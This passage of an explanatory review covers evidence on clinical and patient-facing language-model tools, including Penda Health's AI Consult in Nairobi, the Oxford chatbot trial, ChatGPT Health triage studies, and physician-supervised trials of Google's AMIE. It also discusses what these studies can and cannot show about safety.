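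The cut-off for red also compares two different measures. Accuracy on medical tests is a count of right answers, while the rating is an average of three models' self-reported confidence. If the models tend to be overconfident, few recommendations will turn red. A hospital could check this by collecting a few hundred real recommendations, identifying the wrong ones, and counting how many of those the system had marked red. It would also have to count the correct recommendations marked red, because doctors who see too many false warnings learn to ignore the light.

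### A tool that interrupts only when it sees a problem

The most thorough evidence from real clinics concerns AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer there, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri says the tool helped catch something that would otherwise have been missed. AI Consult receives only what clinicians type, so it presumably helped by prompting a closer examination.

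Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of study and a year's internship. The first version of Penda's AI Consult gave clinicians feedback when they clicked a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the model reviews the record so far and returns one of three colours.

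Green is a tick that requires no action. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but can still reject the advice it gives.

Small decisions about when to run the check made a large difference. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also relaxed the standard for a complete history, because too many red alerts were for missing details that clinicians there do not routinely record. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, still trigger a red alert.

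The model was GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. Penda judged speed more important than a reasoning model's extra ability, and cut the average wait to under three seconds. The results below do not show how a reasoning model would perform in this role. It might give better advice, but it would have to respond before the clinician moved on.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025, after Penda had randomly chosen about half of its clinicians to receive AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group the clinician was in. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and seven of its authors work there.

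These are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The raters therefore still found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits with AI Consult, though two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

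The colours were a useful but rough guide, as the error rates by the tool's last response show.

| Last response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. The tick may also encourage them to think that the model has approved their decision, when it has only found nothing serious enough to raise. A clinician who takes the tick as approval would be wrong about a third of treatment plans. For tests and scans, the colours did not separate good decisions from bad ones at all.

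Early in the study, the main problem was that clinicians ignored advice. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how they compared with others. That share fell to 20%. Treatment errors fell by about 4% in the first month, when slow responses also made the tool less useful, and by 13% in the main period.

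That coaching risks rewarding clinicians for following wrong advice, because it measures them by how many red alerts they clear, and they can clear a wrong alert by following it. A fairer measure would also credit them for rejecting bad advice, though someone would have to review individual cases to identify when they did.

### Whether patients got better

In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered.

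A more reliable test soon followed, in which researchers lost touch with only about 1% of patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), report a trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, still running on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

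Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the estimate slightly favors AI Consult, with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients and a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The direction may have changed because the two groups had different shares of patients from each clinic. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI Consult patients but only 9% of the others. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

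The expert panel judged the clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may not improve outcomes measurably within two weeks. Some of the improvement may also have been in the records rather than the care. A tool that repeatedly prompts for more detail produces fuller notes, and reviewers who see only the notes may mistake them for better care.

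The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them. It rated 91.8% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged these decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, disregarding it seems to have been a bigger problem among the Nairobi clinicians than trusting it too much. But the review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often the tool failed to flag a serious problem.

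How safe a tool looks also depends on who checks it. Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough detail to score. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by many of the researchers who ran the trial, covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when that version was still in use. Its panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. Either the two teams had different standards for harm, or the tool changed between the reviews. A hospital should ask who carried out a safety audit and what they counted as harmful.

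Another trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copy a model's views wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about copying, but it also means the chatbot had little visible effect on the doctors' decisions. The trial does not show what they would have done if the chatbot had given them a confident but wrong diagnosis.

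### What to find out about a tool

General training teaches doctors that language models make mistakes. They also need facts about a particular tool to decide when to distrust it. The table gives four such facts for AI Consult, from the two large Penda studies.

| What to find out | Answer for AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Which patients it is for | People with acute problems at Penda's clinics; only 1.5% of patients in the randomised trial were over 55 |
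| Which version researchers tested | AI Consult 2.0 with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o |
| Where it has failed | It did not catch a misdiagnosis in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, or an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection |
| What it cannot see | Anything the clinician has not typed |

The woman on the stairs is 58, and the trial included very few people her age. It also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival. AI Consult might handle her case well, but the trial gives her doctor almost no evidence that it would.

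The tested version matters because Penda designed the tool so that another model could easily replace GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and treat their results as applying to one version. But a newer model can be worse at some tasks. In KlinikeBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra made better diagnoses than GPT-5.4 but took all the required actions in fewer cases. Clinicians who have learned where the old model fails may also look for the new model's errors in the wrong places. When a supplier changes the model, it should at least tell clinicians, and preferably run the old test cases again.

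Warnings about known failures are most useful when they are specific. One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient could not keep any medicine down. A clinician who knows this can overrule that alert quickly and spend more time on others. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help clinicians decide which alerts to overrule, and they soon stop reading it.

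Missing inputs are the hardest of the four to notice because the output looks the same without them. In three of the 12 patient safety reports that Korom and colleagues examined, the tool could not have helped because the necessary detail was never entered or the patient left before care was complete. Some clinicians also used to write their notes after the patient went to collect medicines, so the alerts came too late. Before relying on a tool, the woman's doctor should ask whether it has her knee operation, her medicines and today's oxygen reading. A short list of the model's inputs beside its answer would let the doctor check this in a few seconds.

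### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a model for years may become worse at working without it, and so less able to catch its errors. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. This AI marks suspicious spots on the video. Finding a growth on a screen is a different skill from taking a history or weighing possible diagnoses, so the study is weak evidence about language models.

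The evidence from AI Consult points the other way. Korom and colleagues counted visits in which the model's first response was red, before the clinician had received any advice on that part of the case. The share fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which it may be, but clinicians may also have learned to write notes that GPT-4o was less likely to rate red. The study lasted less than three months, and clinicians in the group with the tool had it throughout. To find out whether these clinicians had gained or lost skill, researchers would have to switch the tool off and assess how they manage their next patients.

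## Patients who consult a model on their own

The clinicians in the last section could compare a model's advice with what they already knew. The woman on the stairs can't do that when she asks ChatGPT, and she also has to do much of the work of a consultation herself. She has to decide what to mention, find the important sentence in the reply, remember it and act on it. Even a model with thorough information about blood clots may still not help her, because any of these steps can go wrong.

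### The Oxford trial

The main evidence comes from a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

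| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as those without one. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. If a third of chatbot users named one, that ratio means about 47% of the other group did.

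A relevant condition appeared in about 95% of the models' answers when researchers asked them directly for conditions, 69% of their conversations with participants, and only a third of participants' final answers. The second drop is bigger than the first, so even a chatbot that mentioned a relevant condition every time might not have helped much. The first drop may also look larger than it was, because participants may have asked the models about something other than conditions.

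All three chatbots date from 2024, and none of them reasons before answering. The participants were also acting and felt no pain or fear. Their scenarios listed every symptom, so the trial could not measure what patients fail to notice.

### From symptom to action

A woman who is out of breath may not realize that her sore calf is part of the same problem. If she doesn't, she won't mention it to the model.

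People often give chatbots incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16, participants left necessary information out of their first message. They added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be.

A doctor would make up for this by asking questions, but models seldom do. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 cases built from medical dialogues and consultations, with each case revealed in up to three stages. At each stage, the model replied to the patient, and GPT-5.5 classified the reply as asking for information, advising self-care, recommending a non-urgent visit or recommending urgent care. When the right step was to ask, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction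 to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. These figures may be a little low, because the researchers capped replies at 300 tokens, which could have cut off a question at the end of a long reply.

Long replies are themselves a problem. When the researchers told ChatGPT-5.5, with extended thinking on, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", it began with advice to sit down and sip water. It then listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, cited two health organisations and gave several common causes. It did not ask until the end whether the room was spinning and whether the user could walk steadily. Everything in the reply is reasonable, but a dizzy person may not read as far as the questions. A kind tone can also hide omissions. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5 grader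 scored sympathetic replies too highly when they left out safety steps, until clinicians corrected it. Patients could easily make the same mistake.

The patient then has to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The Oxford chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance. A GP on the research team wrote in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when a chatbot mentioned it.

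Finally, the patient acts on advice that can depend on luck. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot replies recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and within days Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their study log, it ran on the thinking version of GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model. They wrote 60 vignettes and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a barrier to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor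 in the next few weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room now.

ChatGPT Health gave advice that was less urgent than the patient needed (*under-triage*) in 51.6% of emergencies, and advice that was more urgent than needed (*over-triage*) in 64.8% of the cases that were safe to monitor at home. The first figure led to headlines such as Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*.

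That figure covers only two conditions.

| Emergency | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. After the researchers added the last four conditions during peer review, one referee remarked that the model seemed to handle emergencies better than they had first suggested. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that are still developing. In the asthma case, it repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the blood gas result pointed to approaching respiratory failure. In the ketoacidosis case, it made all five of its mistakes when it had the laboratory results, and it called the normal ones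 reassuring.

The same referee objected that real users don't have to accept a single-letter answer. The prompt also told ChatGPT Health to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so real patients would probably get worse advice. This is plausible for patients who leave out details, but real patients can also answer the model's questions.

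Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter.

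In every free-text reply counted as a miss, the model recommended seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not measure them. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the free-text replies on the main recommendation alone, so such replies counted as under-triage. A physician who reviewed a sample of the replies considered most of them safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

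Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation corrects triage errors. Their new results do show that the 51.6% figure is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT Health fails in use, but not that the conditional advice is safe, because that depends on what the patient does in the next hour. The advice works if the patient checks their ketones and goes to hospital, but a patient who remembers only "get seen today" may go to bed instead. The Oxford trial suggests that people often lose the important part of a reply.

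It is also unclear whether more reasoning improves triage. In a single run with extra triage instructions, Claude Opus was right 81.7% of the time with extended thinking and 86.7% without it. Claude Sonnet also did better without it, but by a smaller margin. In both models, extended thinking mainly led to more over-triage.

### What each mistake costs

Under-triage can kill someone who would have survived with prompt treatment. Over-triage usually means a night in a waiting room and, in some countries, a large bill. It also adds to crowding in emergency departments, which research cited by Hua and colleagues links to delays and worse outcomes for other people. A patient who has gone to hospital twice unnecessarily may ignore the advice the third time.

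Two models tested in CARE-Bench show the trade-off between missing urgent cases and sending people to urgent care unnecessarily. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly sent 16.5% of the others to urgent care, while Gemini Pro missed 37.3% and wrongly sent 6.0%. If 1,000 people consulted each model and 50 of them needed urgent care, GPT-5.5 would miss about 5 urgent cases and wrongly send about 157 people to urgent care, while Gemini Pro would miss about 19 and wrongly send about 57.

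| Model | Urgent cases missed | Needless urgent visits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 157 |
| Gemini Pro | 19 | 57 |

GPT-5.5 catches 14 more urgent cases and causes 100 more needless visits, or about seven for each extra case it catches:

(157 − 57) ÷ (19 − 5) ≈ 7

The cautious model is the better choice if missing an urgent case is more than seven times as bad as a needless visit, and most people would probably agree that it is. But if only 5 of the 1,000 people need urgent care, the same error rates mean about 76 needless visits for each extra case caught, and the choice is much harder. In CARE-Bench, 19% of the cases were urgent. The share is probably far lower among people who ask a chatbot about their health, so the benchmark makes a cautious model look better than it would in everyday use. The error rates are also rough, because they come from only 51 urgent cases.

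### Designing the conversation

Asking questions before answering has the most evidence of the changes that might help patients. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people discussed their own health questions with a chatbot. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before it answered, and all ten answered at least some of its questions. In the second, the questions came in the middle or at the end of long replies. Only one participant in ten answered them directly, and one participant thought they were rhetorical.

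Sayres and colleagues then moved the answer into a separate column, so that only the questions appeared in the conversation. In the fourth study, 130 people tried this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash in random order. They found the questioning version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The two versions differed in both behaviour and layout, so either could explain the result. The study measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was right or whether anyone acted on it.

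Putting urgent advice first seems sensible, and the model can still ask questions. Hua and colleagues recommend a brief safety precaution followed by a few targeted questions. For the woman on the stairs, the model might write, "Breathlessness after an operation or with a sore leg can be an emergency. Have you had either in the past few weeks?" If she says yes, the next reply can be one sentence long. No trial seems to have compared this order with the usual one.

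It may be safer for chatbots to list fewer diagnoses and make the recommended action more prominent, though this too is untested. A shorter list could help because participants in the Oxford study were bad at choosing among diagnoses. However, a chatbot that offered only one would often have been wrong, since only about a third of the chatbots' suggestions were correct. Making the action more prominent could help because the woman can get to hospital in time without knowing the name of her condition.

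Nurses and doctors often ask patients to repeat a plan in their own words, so that any misunderstanding can be corrected in time. A chatbot could easily do the same, but there is little sign that anyone has tested this. The closest feature may be in a Google tool that helps people prepare for appointments, described in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). The tool updates a summary sheet throughout the conversation, which the user can save. A sheet like this helps a patient remember the plan but doesn't show whether they have understood it.

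Models already tell patients when to seek care. In the free-text replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% told patients to check or watch for signs that would mean they needed more urgent care. Nobody has measured how often patients follow such instructions. They are probably easier to follow when they include a deadline, such as "Go to hospital if you are still breathless in an hour", than when they say "seek care if symptoms persist".

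### "Talk to your doctor"

Most health chatbots tell users to consult a professional. The Google tool displays a notice that no professional has reviewed its output, that it is not medical advice, and that users should call emergency services in an emergency. All three groups in that study saw the same notice, so comparing them can't show whether the notice works.

Such notices probably help little. A notice that appears on every screen contains no information about the patient reading it. It also doesn't specify how soon to see a doctor. Timing was the whole problem in the asthma case, where ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor but allowed up to two days. A recommendation to see a doctor can also replace the question that would have shown how urgent the visit was. In CARE-Bench, the most common error when a model should have asked a question was to recommend a non-urgent visit instead. With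 the short instruction, this happened in 42% of those cases.

A notice that appears only when a patient needs it could be more useful, if it appears reliably. ChatGPT Health has a crisis notice for people at risk of suicide. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the notice appeared in 41 of 224 responses to seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the person had identified a method. The notice appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario included no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it included results that had no bearing on the danger.

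Better-worded warnings may help. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on how AI companies should communicate risk. Participants in five groups read standardised health conversations, and the experiment measures their trust in language models and their confidence in deciding when to rely on them. A warning could change both without making anyone more likely to go to hospital when they should.

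### Other languages and smaller models

Most of this evidence comes from English speakers using large models over the internet. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested five small models that can run offline on ordinary computers, along with one large Gemini model. They asked the models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question describes a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because the full course takes six months and stopping early encourages drug resistance.

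Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models (average) | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Depending on the definition of harm, 25% or 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, compared with 5% of their English ones. The two raters disagreed mainly about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harmful. Google's small medical model MedGemma returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 sometimes answered in Swahili. Oladimeji and colleagues go too far in describing the small models as harmful on average in Hausa, because an average near zero can come from useless answers as well as dangerous ones, and the second rater's average was 0.18.

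The study includes only 128 answers, but the gap between the small models and Gemini is too wide for its limitations to explain. The two models trained on medicine did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size. A health service learns very little about a small model's safety in Hausa by testing it in English.

Consistent answers do not guarantee safety in languages other than English. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model in a simulation with 30 Japanese symptom vignettes. The model continued to under-triage patients with warning signs even at settings that made its answers more repeatable.

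### When the alternative is no care

Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Without a chatbot, many people would realistically use a search engine, ask a relative or go without advice.

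How much harm a model's mistake does depends on what the patient would have done without it. Suppose a model wrongly tells two people with blood clots to rest at home. The first was about to go to hospital and now stays home, which puts her life at risk. The second was going to stay home anyway because she can't afford a visit, so the bad advice has changed little. If the model had correctly told both to go, only the second could have gained. The same model can therefore be useful to people with poor access to care even if it is dangerous for those with good access.

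The argument applies only to advice about whether to seek care. A model can still leave an isolated patient worse off by recommending the wrong drug or telling them to stop the right one. Advice to go to the emergency department is also of little use if the nearest one is a day's journey away. The Oxford trial can't settle whether the argument holds, because its participants could search the internet and lived in a country with a national health service. To test it, researchers would have to run a trial among people who have no clinician to turn to.

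In the Hausa study, Gemini answered well, but it needs an internet connection. The case for patient use can be strongest where clinics are scarce, but if the connection there is also poor, people are more likely to end up with one of the small models, which are worse.

### Reducing the harm

In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) apply the reasoning behind needle exchanges to chatbots. People will ask chatbots health questions whatever doctors advise, so the practical aim is to make that use safer. The paper's advice to patients emphasises checking the model's answers. Patients can check a drug dose against the leaflet, but a woman who gets breathless on the stairs can't look up whether the cause is anxiety.

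The studies above suggest more specific advice, although nobody seems to have tested whether people who follow it do better. Someone with crushing chest pain, sudden weakness on one side or severe trouble breathing should call an ambulance before typing anything. Otherwise, the first message should include the person's age, illnesses and medicines, any recent operation, long journey or pregnancy, and how the symptoms began, even if some of this seems irrelevant. It also helps to ask what other information would be useful, and to avoid suggesting an answer, for example by asking "What could cause this?" rather than "Is this just stress?"

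Before closing the chat, the patient should ask what to do tonight and what would make the symptoms an emergency, and write down both answers. Patients should be more suspicious of reassurance than of advice to get help, because wrong reassurance usually does more harm. If the symptoms get worse, the patient should get help, regardless of the model's earlier answers. No one should start or stop a prescribed medicine based only on a chatbot's answer.

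Showing the conversation to a doctor afterwards also helps. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, has warned that GPs increasingly have to begin appointments by correcting wrong information from AI, Pulse reports. A GP who can read the whole chat can fix the mistake more quickly, and may notice that the patient never told the model about an operation.

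## Supervising a model that talks to patients

A GP who reads a chat at the next appointment can correct its mistakes, but by then the patient may have acted on them. Some clinics and companies arrange for a physician to step in sooner. The physician can watch the conversation live, approve the advice before the patient sees it, read every conversation afterwards, or check only a sample. Each option takes less physician time than the one before it but lets more errors reach patients.

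### What a physician can stop, and at what cost

Suppose the woman on the stairs describes her breathlessness to a clinic's chatbot one evening, and its answer is that she is anxious and can rest at home. A physician watching live can intervene before the chat ends. If a physician has to approve the advice first, they can tell her to go to hospital instead, but she has to wait until they reach her case. A physician who reads the chat the next morning can phone her, but by then she may be too ill to answer. If the clinic checks only one conversation in ten, probably nobody will read hers.

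The table compares the physician time needed for 1,000 conversations, using illustrative figures of 20 minutes for each conversation and three minutes for a physician to read it and the advice it contains.

| Supervision | What it can stop | Physician time |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | A harmful statement as it appears, or a missing question while the patient can still answer | 333 hours |
| Sign-off before release | Wrong advice that the patient has not yet seen | 50 hours |
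| Review afterwards | Harm that has not happened yet, if the clinic can reach the patient | 50 hours |
| Checking 10% | A mistake that the model keeps making, after it has affected some patients | 5 hours |

Sign-off and later review take the same reading time, but sign-off is more expensive to staff because patients are waiting, whereas later review can be done when staff are less busy. Physicians at Alan, a French health insurer, have to rate each reply from its chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, so someone must always be on duty.

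A transcript also contains only what came up in the conversation. If the woman does not mention her operation and the chatbot does not ask, the physician will find no false statement to correct and will have to notice that something is missing. A physician watching live can at least ask her.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The most detailed evidence on live supervision comes from a study of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental Google chatbot, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study ran from April to November 2025 and appeared in *The Lancet* on October 8, 2026. Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman, who had tested o1 on the same hospital's emergency patients, helped lead it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the work (Libnanews, *AMIE*).

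The patients had booked a prompt primary care appointment for a new, non-emergency problem. Up to five days beforehand, they typed their answers to AMIE on a computer at home. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 in thinking mode, so it reasoned between the patient's messages and kept a running list of possible diagnoses. It led each conversation through five phases, from taking the history to presenting diagnoses that the patient could discuss at the appointment.

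A physician watched every conversation over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. According to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, the physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- someone was in immediate danger of harm
- the chat was causing the patient significant distress
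- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to end the session

Afterwards, the physician held a short safety debrief with the patient, and the researchers sent the clinic a transcript and a summary. The physician could therefore catch a mistake while watching the conversation or during the debrief, and the clinic could still catch it at the appointment, before it did lasting harm.

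Physicians did not stop any conversations, but they had to correct some. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives the *Lancet* figures as one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification. In the hallucination, AMIE placed the date of a past operation in the future. In March, the researchers had counted only three remarks by supervisors. One corrected that date, another checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the third clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The later *Lancet* count may include milder additions, since Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026) gives the example of a physician adding an explanation after AMIE listed cancer as a possibility.

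Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six conversations, or about 6%. This total is a better measure of how much AMIE depended on its supervisors than the number of stops. Two of the three remarks counted in March concerned emergencies, where a small omission can matter most.

The number of patients also varies between accounts. Of the 114 people who started, 100 completed the chat, and in March the researchers reported 100 participants. Two of the 100 did not attend their appointments. One was outside Massachusetts, where state law did not allow the video visit, and the other had recovered. The *Lancet* results cover the remaining 98. Of the 14 who did not finish the chat, five had system failures, and most of the others had technical problems or did not follow the study's rules.

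### How good AMIE's diagnoses were

Three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks after the appointment. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%. A list of seven is useful to a clinician preparing for a visit, but less so to a patient who has to wait for the appointment with all seven possibilities in mind.

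In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. That clinician may have read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. Some of the agreement could therefore have arisen because AMIE influenced the diagnosis that researchers later scored it against. AMIE tended to score higher in these cases, which fits this explanation, but the cases may also have been easier.

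Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the primary care clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. The comparison also favoured AMIE, because the researchers shortened the longer list of diagnoses in each case to match the other, and the longer list was usually AMIE's. With only 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the two were equally good.

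Neither the patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's management plans, which the researchers stored for the comparison. The study therefore tested live supervision of a chatbot that takes a history and names possible diagnoses, but it did not test live supervision of treatment decisions.

Clinicians returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 appointments. In 16 of those 60, they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. This was partly due to the study's procedure, which required staff to transfer the transcripts and email them. Still, a clinic that counts the appointment as a safety check should find out how often clinicians read the chat before the appointment.

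Of the 44 who had read it, 33 found it helpful for preparing and 25 thought it might have changed what they did. One rated the exchange "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had mentioned lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and the patient seemed more anxious afterwards. The supervising physician did not intervene, and the mention probably did not meet any of the stop criteria. Even a medically reasonable diagnosis can be bad for a patient to read alone at home five days before seeing anyone.

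### What no stops in 98 conversations can show

A clean record in a small study is compatible with a rate of trouble that would worry a large clinic. If each conversation has a probability *p* of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 98 is (1 − *p*)⁹⁸. For a true rate of 3%, this gives:

0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05

If 3% of conversations needed a stop, a study of 98 conversations would still have no stops about one time in 20, the usual statistical cutoff. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives roughly the same 3% limit. At a true rate of 1%, the study would have no stops 37% of the time. A clinic with 10,000 such conversations a year would have 100 stops at a 1% rate and 300 at 3%. Using the 100 completed conversations instead of 98 hardly changes the limit.

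Even this calculation treats AMIE as a single system, but after 50 conversations the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller and faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. Each model therefore has a clean record of only about 50 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study. They were English-speaking adults who already belonged to the practice and had a laptop or desktop computer, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients. The researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and the clinic had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care. The woman on the stairs should never have reached AMIE, so the study gives no evidence on whether AMIE would have sent her to hospital. Screening by the stated reason for a visit is also unreliable.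 Two patients had to leave the study during the chat, one because of a pregnancy and one because of a mental health problem, neither of which matched the reason the clinic had recorded.

Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more careful. They may not have pasted in alarming articles or argued with the chatbot as people do at home. According to Portfolio, Rodman told reporters that no patient would have relied on the chatbot without a real physician behind it.

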